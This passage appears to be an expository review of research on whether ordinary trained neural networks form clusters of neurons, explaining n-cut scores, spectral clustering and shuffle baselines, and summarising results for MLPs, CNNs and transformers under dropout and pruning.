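# Clusters of neurons in networks trained without a modularity penalty

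## What a cluster of neurons is and how it is measured

A neural network is a computer program made of many small units, or neurons, with adjustable connections between them. Training on examples sets the strength of those connections. A cluster is a group of neurons connected strongly to one another and weakly to the rest of the network. Some engineers design networks to have clusters. Most networks, though, are trained only to do a task well, with no reward for dividing into parts. Several research groups have looked for clusters in those networks.

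Their reason is mostly practical. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) argues that an engineer can examine a modular system one part at a time and then combine the findings into an account of the whole. Going neuron by neuron does not get far. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) points out that modern networks have up to trillions of adjustable numbers, and that a single neuron can have more than 10,000 connections.

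### Neurons, weights and training

Neurons sit in layers. The input layer holds the data, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the output layer holds the answer, for instance one score for each kind of object the image might show. The layers in between are hidden layers. Each neuron outside the input layer computes a single number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before it:

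activation of neuron j = σ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · activation of neuron i + bias of neuron j)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, the bias is a constant specific to neuron j, and σ is a fixed non-linear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. When neuron i is active, a large positive weight raises neuron j's sum, a large negative weight lowers it, and a weight near zero hardly changes it.

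In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Studies in this literature usually use an MLP that sorts 28-by-28-pixel images into ten classes, which are handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset and items of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the network has 1,818 neurons and about 400,000 weights. That is tiny by current standards but already too big to inspect by eye.

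Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) are designed for images. A small grid of weights slides across the whole image and responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs, producing a map of responses called a channel. Each channel takes input from every channel in the previous layer, through a separate grid for each. Studies of clusters in CNNs therefore treat a whole channel as one neuron.

Training starts from random weights (the network "at initialization") and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. Practitioners often add something to this basic recipe:

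- Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, which discourages the network from fitting the training examples too closely.
- An L1 penalty adds a cost proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and drives many of them close to zero.
- An L2 penalty does the same with the sum of squared weights, so it bears hardest on the large ones. Weight decay is a close relative.
- Pruning sets the weakest weights to zero. Filan and colleagues pruned in a final phase of training, going from half the weights to 90% of them.

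None of these has a term that rewards division into modules, so training with any of them counts here as ordinary training. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) used a similar criterion, studying networks "not explicitly trained to be modular". Pruned networks also count as ordinary by this definition, though they are a slightly awkward case. Filan and colleagues described dropout as standard practice but not pruning, and they chose to prune partly because pressure to save connections is a plausible cause of modularity in living things.

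### Three claims about clusters

A claim that a trained network contains clusters can mean any of three things. It can mean that connections are denser or stronger within certain groups of neurons than between them, which can be checked from the weights without running the network. It can mean that certain neurons become active together across many inputs, which takes data to establish. Or it can mean that a group of neurons carries out a recognizable part of the network's overall task. Hod and colleagues call this last property local specialization, the degree to which parts of the network perform sub-tasks that a person could understand. Filan's dissertation similarly distinguishes structural separation from functional specialization. It requires both for modularity, and a network can have one without the other.

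Strong connections, similar responses and a shared sub-task need not occur together. Suppose we train two networks separately on the same task and average their outputs. The halves of the combined network meet only at the inputs and outputs, so its weights form two clearly separated clusters. Yet each half does the whole task, so neither has a sub-task of its own. Matching neurons in the two halves may also respond almost identically, even though no connection links them. Strongly connected neurons can also respond differently. A neuron that combines two unrelated signals has strong weights from both of the neurons that carry them, but those two neurons' responses have nothing in common.

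Neurons that are grouped by function also may not form a cluster in the weights. A group might compute something that every other part of the network uses, so it would have a clear sub-task but strong connections to everywhere, the opposite of a cluster in the weights. Neurons may also fire together only because the features they detect occur together in the data, as wheels and windows do in photographs of cars, while the rest of the network uses those neurons for different purposes.

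Hod and colleagues built two graphs of the same network, one from its weights and one from its neurons' activations over a set of images. The second graph joined any two neurons by the squared Spearman correlation of their activations, which measures how consistently the ranking of one neuron's activations follows the other's. They then tested separately whether the groups from either graph did anything distinctive.

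### Communities in layered networks

The search for clusters in trained networks began by borrowing from network science, which has long had methods for finding "communities", such as groups of friends in a social network. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) pointed out in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* that these methods do not carry over directly. Nearly all of them assume that members of a community have more links with each other than with outsiders, but two neurons in the same layer of a layered network have no link.

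Watanabe and colleagues grouped neurons within one layer by the similarity of their connection patterns. Two neurons belong together if they tend to link to the same neurons in the layer before and the layer after. The researchers first marked each connection as present or absent, depending on whether the absolute value of its weight reached a threshold. They then fitted a statistical model in which each group has its own probabilities of linking to each neuron in the adjacent layers. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which neurons belong to which group and re-estimating the probabilities. They ran it ten times and kept the most likely result.

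To test the method on a case with a known answer, they generated data from three small, unrelated networks, merged the data, and trained one larger network on it. The method split the trained network back into three. When they added random links between the three data-generating networks, the method still recovered nearly the right groups with up to seven bundles of links, and started to fail at eight. This is decent evidence that the method finds parts when they exist. It is weaker evidence about ordinary tasks, because this task combined three unrelated ones and an L1 penalty during training had removed many of the weak connections.

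Watanabe and colleagues also asked whether networks with clearer communities perform better on new data. Their yardstick was the modularity score Q, which takes the share of links that fall inside communities and subtracts the share that chance would put there:

Q = Σᵢ (share of links inside community i − (share of link ends in community i)²)

Because neurons in a layer do not link to each other, Q was computed on a modified graph in which the link between two neurons counts the neighbours they share. On the three-part data, over 300 training runs, higher Q went with lower error on new data, with a correlation of −0.61 under the most favourable settings but only 0.04 under one other. The correlation weakened as the three parts of the input became more dependent on each other. On real data for 1,905 Japanese municipalities it was close to zero (−0.028). Modularity seems to go with good performance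 when the data come in separate parts, and there is little sign of a link otherwise.

A year later the same group acknowledged that they had identified the communities without learning what each one did. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) therefore added two measurements. They measured an input's effect on a community by replacing the input with its average value and recording how much the community's activations changed. They measured a community's effect on an output the same way, replacing the community's activations with their averages and recording the change in the output.

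They tried this on a network that recognizes ten kinds of simple line drawings. One community in the first hidden layer used input from the region where the top of a heart would be, and served mainly to recognize hearts and diamonds. But even this early test showed a gap between structure and function. Several communities in the same layer used similar inputs and fed similar outputs, and the researchers acknowledged that this made it hard to name a specific role for each.

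Filan and colleagues observed that none of these early papers had shown trained networks to be more modular than untrained ones, or than networks with the same weights in a different arrangement. Such comparisons are needed because an algorithm that searches for communities will find some in any network. A group at the University of California, Berkeley had set out to make them in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). That paper covered only MLPs, divided each network into four clusters, and used "modular" and "clusterable" more or less interchangeably.

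The group later replaced it with two papers. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* addressed the question about weights, extended it to CNNs and raised the number of clusters to 12. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* addressed the question about function. I think the split was an improvement because one word had been used for both.

### The weight graph and the n-cut

The Berkeley method starts by turning the network into a weighted graph. Every neuron, including the inputs and outputs, becomes a node. An edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has a weight equal to the absolute value of the weight connecting them in the network, so a strong inhibitory connection counts as much as a strong excitatory one. The graph leaves out biases and any neurons that have no connections after pruning.

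In a CNN, the nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers. The strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute weights in the small grid that links them. Many CNNs rescale each channel by a learned factor (batch normalization), and the method applies the same rescaling to the edges.

Edges in this graph run only between layers, so a cluster with strong internal connections has to span several layers, whereas each of Watanabe and colleagues' communities lies within one layer. Where Hod and colleagues needed groups within a layer, they divided each cluster into subclusters, one per layer.

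Three quantities then lead to the score. The degree of a neuron is the sum of the weights of all its edges. The volume of a group X, vol(X), is the sum of its members' degrees. And W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that run from X to neurons outside it. For a division of the network into k clusters X₁, …, Xₖ, the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

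A low n-cut means that little of each cluster's edge weight leaves it. The division by volume is there for a reason that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains: an algorithm that minimizes only the weight of the cut edges will often just snip a single node off the graph. A lone neuron has no internal edges, so its own term in the n-cut is 1, the maximum. (Von Luxburg's definition puts a factor of one half in front of the sum, so scores from different papers may differ by a factor of two.)

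For example, suppose a network has inputs a and b and outputs c and d, with weights of 3 on edges ac and bd and 1 on edges ad and bc. Every neuron then has degree 4, so the graph has volume 16.

| Division | Weight between the groups | Volumes | N-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 2 | 8 and 8 | 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5 |
| {a} and {b, c, d} | 4 | 4 and 12 | 4/4 + 4/12 ≈ 1.33 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 6 | 8 and 8 | 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5 |
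| {a, b} and {c, d} | 8 | 8 and 8 | 8/8 + 8/8 = 2 |

The division that follows the strong edges scores best by a wide margin. Splitting the network into its two layers gives the worst possible score, because every edge then crosses the boundary.

### Finding the clusters

Trying every division is feasible for four neurons but not for 1,818. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Spectral clustering instead solves an easier problem and converts the solution into clusters.

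It works with a matrix, the graph Laplacian L = D − A, where A lists the edge weights and D has the degrees on its diagonal. The useful property of L is that, if each neuron i receives a number fᵢ, then

fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

This sum is small when strongly connected neurons receive similar numbers. Minimizing the n-cut for two clusters amounts to minimizing the ratio of this sum to fᵀDf when the numbers can take only two values, one for each cluster. Spectral clustering instead allows any numbers, subject to a condition that rules out giving every neuron the same number. The best numbers then come from the eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian D⁻¹L, which a computer can find quickly.

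To find k clusters, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per neuron, so a neuron's k entries can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A standard procedure, k-means, then groups the points. It places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Filan and colleagues used k = 12.

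In the four-neuron network, with the neurons in the order a, b, c, d, the first eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 0, and the second is (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. Neurons a and c are therefore both at the point (1, 1), and b and d are both at (1, −1), so k-means easily separates the two pairs. The second eigenvalue equals the n-cut of the best division because, in this case, the unrestricted solution takes only two values.

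For real networks, there is no guarantee that the clusters from the easier problem come close to the best ones, as von Luxburg stresses. The "n-cut of a network" reported in a study is the n-cut of the division this algorithm returned, and a better division may exist.

### Reading the score

An n-cut of 9 or 10 is easier to interpret when divided by k, which gives a probability. Each edge has two ends, one at each neuron. If we pick a cluster uniformly at random, then pick one of the edge ends in it with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the n-cut divided by k is the probability that the edge leads out of the cluster. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes an equivalent random walk along the edges, in which a low n-cut means that the walker seldom changes cluster. In the four-neuron network divided into {a, c} and {b, d}, the probability of leaving is 0.5 / 2, or one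 in four.

If neurons are assigned at random to 12 clusters of equal volume, an edge stays within its cluster about one time in 12, so the chance of leaving is about 11/12 and the n-cut is about 11. Untrained networks score somewhat lower because the algorithm can find a better division than a random one, even when the weights are random. Filan and colleagues measured 10.2 to 10.4 for their MLPs at initialization, 10.90 to 10.95 for small CNNs, and only 8.45 to 8.63 for a version of VGG-16, a much deeper CNN. Because the starting point depends on the architecture, an n-cut of 9 after training would be a clear drop for the MLPs but a rise for the VGG.

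The n-cut also depends on the number of clusters. With four clusters, assigning neurons at random gives an n-cut of about 3, and the untrained MLPs in the 2020 paper scored between 2.3 and 2.45. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the n-cut, so a network cannot lower it just by having larger weights overall.

Absolute clusterability is how low the n-cut is, and training raises it when the n-cut falls below its value at initialization.

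### Comparing with shuffled copies

The n-cut may fall during training only because training makes weights uneven, with a few large and many small. Unevenness alone can produce clusters wherever the large weights happen to fall. To separate this effect from real organization, Filan and colleagues made 50 copies of each trained MLP, shuffled the weights at random within each layer, and ran the whole procedure again on every copy. Each copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, including the zeros, but in a random arrangement. For CNNs, they shuffled the edges between channels after building the graph. The 50 resulting n-cuts form the shuffle baseline, and relative clusterability is how far the trained network's n-cut lies below them.

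The four-neuron network is small enough to work out every shuffle. Two weights of 3 and two of 1 can be placed on the four edges in six ways. In two of them, the strong edges share no neuron, and the best n-cut is 0.5. In the other four, the strong edges meet at a neuron, and the best n-cut is about 1.07. The average is 0.88, whereas four equal weights would give 1, so uneven weights alone lower the score on average. A third of the arrangements reach the lowest score, 0.5, so a network this small cannot be surprisingly clusterable under any arrangement of its weights.

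One of the two statistics used for this comparison is the p-value, the chance of a score at least as low as the network's own if its arrangement of weights were no better than random. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the formula (b + 1)/(w + 1), where w is the number of shuffles and b is the number that score as low as the original or lower. The added 1 counts the original, which is one of the possible arrangements. Much statistical software leaves it out and can return a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns against this error, because no finite number of shuffles can show that a result is impossible by chance.

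With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or just under 0.02, so the networks that Filan and colleagues count as having p below 0.02 are those that beat all 50 of their shuffles. The 2020 paper used 320 shuffles, which allows p-values down to 1/321. For the four-neuron network, about 17 of 50 shuffles would tie with the original, giving a p-value of roughly 0.35.

Once a network has a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, the p-value is at its minimum, however large or small the gap. The Z-score still varies with the size of the gap. It is the network's n-cut minus the average n-cut of the shuffles, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffles' n-cuts, so a more negative value means a network further below its baseline. For the four-neuron network it is about −1.4. Because the gap is measured in standard deviations, a small difference in n-cut can still give a strongly negative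 Z-score if the shuffles all have nearly the same n-cut.

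## Are trained networks more clusterable than random ones?

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan and colleagues compared trained MLPs and CNNs with untrained networks and with shuffled copies of themselves. The two comparisons often give different results. Small MLPs trained on handwritten digits were slightly more clusterable than both baselines. A deep CNN trained on small photographs was slightly more clusterable than its untrained versions but far less clusterable than its shuffled copies. When trained networks are more clusterable than their shuffled copies, the difference is typically a few percent.

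### Small networks

The simplest case is an MLP trained on MNIST with no dropout, weight penalty or pruning. Before training, MLPs in this study have an n-cut between 10.2 and 10.4. After training, the MNIST networks averaged 10.024, against 10.165 for their shuffled copies, and each of the five had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its own copies. Training therefore made the networks more clusterable, both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffled copies.

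Trained networks are only slightly more clusterable than untrained networks or shuffled copies of themselves. With 12 clusters, the untrained n-cut of 10.3 means that about 86% of a typical cluster's edge weight leads out of it. The figure is 83.5% after training and 84.7% for the shuffled copies. Because the shuffled copies also have a lower n-cut than the untrained networks, about half of the fall in n-cut, measured from the middle of the initial range, comes from uneven weights. The other half depends on which neurons the strong weights connect.

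Small CNNs trained on the same digits, again without regularization, gave a different result. None of the five scored below all its shuffles. The comparison with the MLPs is imperfect because only the MLP graphs include the inputs and outputs. Still, learning to recognize digits is not enough to make every network relatively clusterable.

The type of image also matters. For *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the same group trained ten MLPs on each of three datasets without dropout. The third dataset was CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, trucks and frogs. The researchers converted these photographs to greyscale and shrank them to the size of MNIST digits. They pruned 90% of each network's weights and divided the network into four clusters, so the scores are on a lower scale than those above.

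| Training images | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 320 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.000 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 | 98.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.880 | 1.992 | 10 of 10 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 2.001 | 1 of 10 | 41.5% |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks had a higher n-cut than all 320 of their shuffles, which means their trained weights were harder to divide into four clusters than the same weights arranged at random. If the trained arrangements were no different from random ones, a network would land above all its shuffles about once in 321 attempts, so five in ten is far too many to be chance.

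Poor accuracy does not seem to explain the result for MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout. MLPs are poorly suited to photographs, and these networks misclassified more than half of the test images. But the MLPs trained with dropout were at most one percentage point more accurate, and nine out of ten of them beat all their shuffles. There was also no clear relation between n-cut and accuracy among networks trained on the same data in the same way.

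The n-cuts of the CIFAR-10 networks also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.14, four times that of the MNIST networks and eight times that of the shuffles. All ten networks had the same architecture, data and training procedure, but one scored below all its shuffles and five scored above all of theirs. Measuring only one network could therefore have suggested that trained networks are either more or less clusterable than their shuffles.

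Some of this depends on the number of clusters, as the researchers obtained similar results with seven and ten clusters but different ones with two. All the networks in the table are also far from separable. At an n-cut of 2.000, half of a typical cluster's edge weight still leaves it. The researchers described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

### A deep CNN that loses to its shuffles

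Filan and colleagues also trained versions of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where comparisons with the two baselines gave opposite results. Without regularization, the trained network had an n-cut of 8.189, while its shuffled copies averaged 3.819. About 68% of the edge weight of a typical cluster in the trained network connected to neurons outside the cluster, compared with 32% in the shuffled copies. Under most of the other training conditions, VGG-16 was also not relatively clusterable.

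The comparison with initialization is less clear because the paper is inconsistent. In the text, Filan and colleagues write that VGGs trained without pruning are no more clusterable than at initialization, where the n-cut lies between 8.45 and 8.63. But their appendix lists lower n-cuts for some conditions, and the unregularized network's 8.189 is about 3% below the bottom of the initial range. By the measured values, training slightly raised absolute clusterability in some conditions.

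The shuffled networks are the more surprising part of this result. Shuffling the trained weights gave an n-cut just below that of an untrained network for the MNIST networks, but less than half the untrained value for the VGG. The trained VGG evidently has a distribution of weights that allows very low n-cuts, but the actual arrangement of those weights gives a much higher one. It is doubtful that shuffled copies with such low n-cuts are a fair comparison for a deep CNN, so this difference may not tell us much about the network's organization.

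### Networks trained on ImageNet

The most often cited results for larger networks come from six CNNs trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Filan and colleagues found that these networks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. VGG-16's n-cut was about 5% below the average of its shuffled copies. The difference was about 1.4% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and about 1% for Inception-V3, which applies several sizes of filter side by side.

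These differences can be tiny even when they are statistically significant. Since the n-cut is proportional to the chance that an edge leads out of its cluster, lowering it by 1% lowers that chance by less than one percentage point. An engineer who wanted to study Inception-V3 one cluster at a time would be hardly better off than with a shuffled copy. The 5% reduction for VGG-16 is somewhat better, but it lowers the chance by at most five percentage points.

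The comparison also used only one trained copy of each network. The p-value accounts for randomness in the shuffles but not in training, so it does not indicate what a second ResNet-50 would score. A second copy could score differently, as the CIFAR-10 MLPs varied a lot between runs. VGG-16's result also depended on the training dataset. Its n-cut was lower than that of its shuffles when it was trained on ImageNet, but more than twice theirs when it was trained on CIFAR-10.

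### The claim that networks are "highly unclusterable"

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) later reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, they reported finding "pretrained models to be highly unclusterable". They wanted to split a layer into clusters that a researcher could study separately, so they started from this measurement and developed a training penalty to produce such clusters.

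The networks in question were small. One was an MLP with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST, and the other was a CNN with a single convolutional layer followed by fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Golechha and colleagues adapted the spectral clustering of Filan and colleagues to a single weight matrix, which holds the connections between two adjacent layers. The method divides the neurons on each side into k groups and pairs every group on the input side with one on the output side. The score is the share of the weight that runs between paired groups. In the later version of the work, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, defined it with squared weights:

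C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Squaring makes large weights count for more and prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling out. A score of 1 means no connections run between clusters, and k random clusters of equal size score about 1/k. In the four-neuron network with two weights of 3 and two of 1, the best division keeps 18 of the 20 units of squared weight inside the clusters, for a score of 0.9. Using absolute weights instead would give 0.75.

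With two clusters, the CIFAR-10 network scored 0.6, where chance would give 0.5. The score fell as the number of clusters rose. Grouping connections by how similarly they changed during training helped somewhat, but the clusters still scored close to chance. Networks trained with the modularity penalty reached 0.99.

Golechha and colleagues withdrew the preprint of the 2024 paper in July 2025, explaining that some of their interpretations had been incorrect and that the techniques did not scale well. They referred readers to the 2025 paper, which again gives 0.6 for two clusters in ordinary networks and describes those clusters as "highly enmeshed". But in the 2025 paper, the clusters of penalized networks no longer appeared more specialized than those of ordinary ones.

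This does not contradict Filan and colleagues. If clusters have equal volume, the n-cut can be converted to the share of absolute edge weight inside clusters, which is 1 − n-cut/k. For the MNIST networks with an n-cut of 10.024, that share is 16.5%, compared with 8.3% for random clusters and 15.3% for the shuffled copies. Such a network is "more clusterable than chance" because it is more clusterable than all its shuffled copies, but it is also "highly enmeshed" because five-sixths of its edge weight runs between clusters.

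The two groups used different baselines because they asked different questions. Filan and colleagues asked whether training makes the weights more clustered than chance would. Golechha and colleagues asked whether the clusters are separate enough to study in isolation, and for that purpose the share of weight between clusters matters more than any comparison with shuffles. Their result can't be used to answer the first question, because even in a shuffled network, a search for good clusters will usually find some that score better than random ones. A score of 0.6 could therefore come from a network that is no more organized than its shuffles, or only slightly more.

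### Transformers

All the networks so far are MLPs or CNNs, but current language models are transformers. A transformer passes information through a series of blocks, each with two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. The other part is an MLP that processes each position separately, and its weights can form a graph, as any other MLP's can.

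*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) applied the n-cut and the shuffle test to DeiT-III, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The MLP in each of its 12 blocks has 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs, with about 4.7 million weights. Zhang divided each MLP into 12 clusters and compared its n-cut with those of 20 shuffled copies. In every block, the trained MLP's n-cut was lower than the average for its shuffled copies.

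| Blocks | N-cut below shuffles by |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.45 in each |
| 4 to 7 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| 8 to 12 | 0.10 to 0.21 |

The average gap between the trained networks and their shuffled copies is 0.27, and the gap is clearly wider in the early blocks. Even the smallest gap is about 50 standard deviations, because random differences between shuffles largely average out in a graph with millions of weights, leaving a standard deviation of only about 0.002. The average gap means that the share of a typical cluster's edge weight that leads outside the cluster is about two percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies.

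This is good evidence that the weights of one ordinary transformer are not arranged at random, but it is not evidence of large modules. About a fifth of the clusters each contain less than 1% of a block's neurons. Zhang also treated each block separately and left out the attention weights, so we can't tell from the measurements whether a cluster in one block continues into the next. Pruning the network to 90% widened the average gap to 1.03, while a further round of training without pruning left it unchanged. The pruned network's gap was only 0.48 when compared with shuffles that kept the pruned weights in place.

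The nearest equivalent for a language model is Golechha and colleagues' measurement of Pythia-70m, a small transformer with about 70 million parameters, before they trained it further with their penalty.

| Number of clusters | Pythia-70m | Chance (1/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.601 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.211 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.125 |

With two clusters, Pythia-70m scores about the same as the CIFAR-10 network. With four or more, its score is indistinguishable from chance, and in three cases slightly below it. The table is weak evidence that language models such as Pythia-70m lack clusters in their weights, because scores below chance suggest a problem with the search. A search for clusters should do at least a little better than random groups, even on random weights. One possible cause is the way the groups are paired. The algorithm printed in the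 2024 paper by Golechha and colleagues groups the input neurons and the output neurons in separate steps, and lists no step for matching the two sets of groups. Badly matched groups would pull the score towards chance even if the weights did contain clusters.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped attention heads in GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. Attention heads move information between words, and this version of GPT-2 has 144 of them. The study linked two heads if at least one of three possible channels between them met its selection criterion, then searched for the division with the highest modularity score Q. It found five communities among the 133 heads in the main connected part of the graph, with a Q of 0.283.

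A Q of 0.283 is not by itself a sign of unusual grouping. Standard approximations for random graphs put the best achievable Q at about 0.27 or 0.28 for 133 nodes joined by 717 equal links, the size of this graph. The comparison is rough because this graph's links are not all equal. The grouping of GPT-2's five known induction heads is more interesting. These heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and help to predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. In ten searches from random starting points, all five landed in the same community every time.

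## Experiments that vary dropout, pruning and weight penalties

Dropout, pruning and weight penalties change how clusterable a network is, sometimes by more than the rest of training does. Filan and colleagues trained five networks under each condition and measured their clusterability just before pruning and at the end of training. In MLPs, dropout and pruning both widen the gap in clusterability between a network and its shuffled copies. The results for CNNs are mixed, and L1 and L2 penalties have no consistent effect.

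### Dropout

The MLPs trained with dropout were more clusterable than those trained without it. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* gives a reason to expect dropout to lower clusterability, which is that a neuron does better to draw on many inputs than to rely on a few if any of them may vanish at the next training step. The networks in this table had either no dropout or a dropout rate of one half.

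| Images | Pruned | Dropout | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | no | 10.024 | 10.165 |
| MNIST | no | yes | 9.97 | 10.30 |
| MNIST | yes | no | 8.880 | 9.183 |
| MNIST | yes | yes | 8.350 | 9.247 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | no | 9.884 | 10.080 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | yes | 9.698 | 10.052 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | no | 8.687 | 9.032 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | yes | 8.110 | 9.131 |

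In every row, all five networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles, so the conditions differ only in the size of the gap. For pruned MNIST networks, dropout roughly tripled the gap, from 0.303 to 0.897. Without dropout, 74.0% of a typical cluster's edge weight leads out of the cluster, compared with 76.5% in the shuffled copies. With dropout, the figures are 69.6% and 77.1%. The shuffled copies have about the same n-cut in both cases, so the larger gap comes from which neurons the strong weights connect, not from the weights becoming more uneven.

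Dropout has a much smaller effect before pruning. On MNIST it lowered the n-cut by only about 0.05, and the gap between the trained and shuffled networks widened mainly because the shuffled networks had higher n-cuts.

The effect on pruned MLPs does not depend on the choice of 12 clusters. Filan and colleagues repeated the measurement with other numbers of clusters, using ten networks per condition and 320 shuffles of each network. The table shows how far the n-cut of pruned MNIST networks lay below the average of their shuffles.

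| Number of clusters | Gap without dropout | Gap with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.003 | −0.009 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.199 |
| 7 | 0.154 | 0.490 |
| 10 | 0.260 | 0.733 |
| 12 | 0.303 | 0.897 |

Dropout makes the gap about three to five times as large, except with two clusters, where there is no gap in the expected direction with or without dropout.

The 2020 paper also reports the result for shrunken CIFAR-10 photographs, although the researchers had to lower the dropout rate to 0.2 because the network failed to learn at 0.5. The fall in n-cut had a Z-statistic of about 4 on CIFAR-10 and about 13 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Scores also varied less from run to run with dropout than without it. The finding is therefore solid for small MLPs, but dropout lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on pruned MNIST networks and nearly three points on Fashion-MNIST.

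The small CNNs in the next table had a dropout rate of 0.25 in their convolutional layers, and the VGG-16 networks had a different rate in each layer.

| Network and images | Dropout | N-cut before pruning | Shuffles | N-cut after pruning | Shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, MNIST | no | 10.687 | 10.673 | 10.462 | 10.034 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | yes | 10.688 | 10.698 | 10.267 | 10.073 |
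| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | no | 10.643 | 10.671 | 10.377 | 10.060 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | yes | 10.615 | 10.646 | 9.974 | 9.951 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | no | 8.189 | 3.819 | 8.133 | 3.603 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | yes | 8.844 | 8.283 | 6.341 | 7.977 |

In the small CNNs, dropout lowered the n-cut after pruning, but never below that of the shuffles. Without dropout, the pruned VGG had an n-cut well above that of its shuffles. With dropout, all five pruned VGGs had lower n-cuts than all 50 of their shuffles, as did four of the five trained with both dropout and an L2 penalty (6.135 on average, against 7.994 for the shuffles).

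The VGG result is weaker than it looks, because dropout changed the shuffled networks used as the baseline as well as the trained networks. Among pruned VGGs, dropout lowered the n-cut of the trained networks by 1.8 and raised the average n-cut of the shuffled ones by 4.4. So about 70% of the change in the difference between them comes from a change in the distribution of the weights, which made the shuffled networks much harder to divide. The fall of 1.8 is still large, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with shuffled networks, but it appears only when dropout is combined with pruning. Before pruning, the VGGs with dropout had an n-cut of 8.844, which is higher than without dropout or at initialization.

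### Pruning

Filan and colleagues trained their MLPs for 20 epochs, or passes through the training images, then for another 20 with pruning. Pruning lowered the n-cut of the MNIST networks without dropout from 10.024 to 8.880, about four times as much as the first 20 epochs had.

Most of that fall comes from the number of zeros, not from how the weights are organized. The average of the shuffled copies, which have just as many zeros as the trained networks, fell from 10.165 to 9.183, 86% as far as the trained networks fell. When only a tenth of the weights remain, a hidden neuron has about 26 links to the next layer instead of 256. With so few links, some groups of neurons have few links to the outside by chance, and the clustering algorithm finds them. Beyond this, pruning widened the gap between trained and shuffled networks from 0.14 to 0.30 without dropout and from about 0.33 to 0.90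 with it.

In small CNNs, pruning had the opposite effect and lowered relative clusterability. The n-cut of the unregularized MNIST networks fell slightly, from 10.687 to 10.462, but the n-cut of their shuffles fell further, from 10.673 to 10.034. The networks therefore went from having about the same n-cut as their shuffles to having a clearly higher one. Filan and colleagues pruned 40 of these small CNNs across four kinds of regularization and two datasets, and none had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles.

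The same pruning rate changes the graph of the small CNN less than that of an MLP, which may matter here. An edge in an MLP's graph is a single weight, so pruning 90% of the weights removes 90% of the edges. An edge between two channels of the CNN sums nine weights and disappears only when all nine are pruned. If weights were pruned at random, this would happen to about 39% of the edges. The pruned CNN's graph is therefore much denser than the pruned MLP's.

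### Which connections survive and how strong they are

An ordinary shuffle moves the zeros along with the other weights. If a pruned network is more clustered than its ordinary shuffles, the cause could be which connections survived pruning, how strong those connections are, or both.

Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights within each layer, so the connections that survived pruning stayed in place but their strengths changed. Comparing the trained network with these topology-preserving shuffles isolates the effect of the strengths. Comparing the topology-preserving shuffles with ordinary ones, which also move the zeros, isolates the effect of which connections survive.

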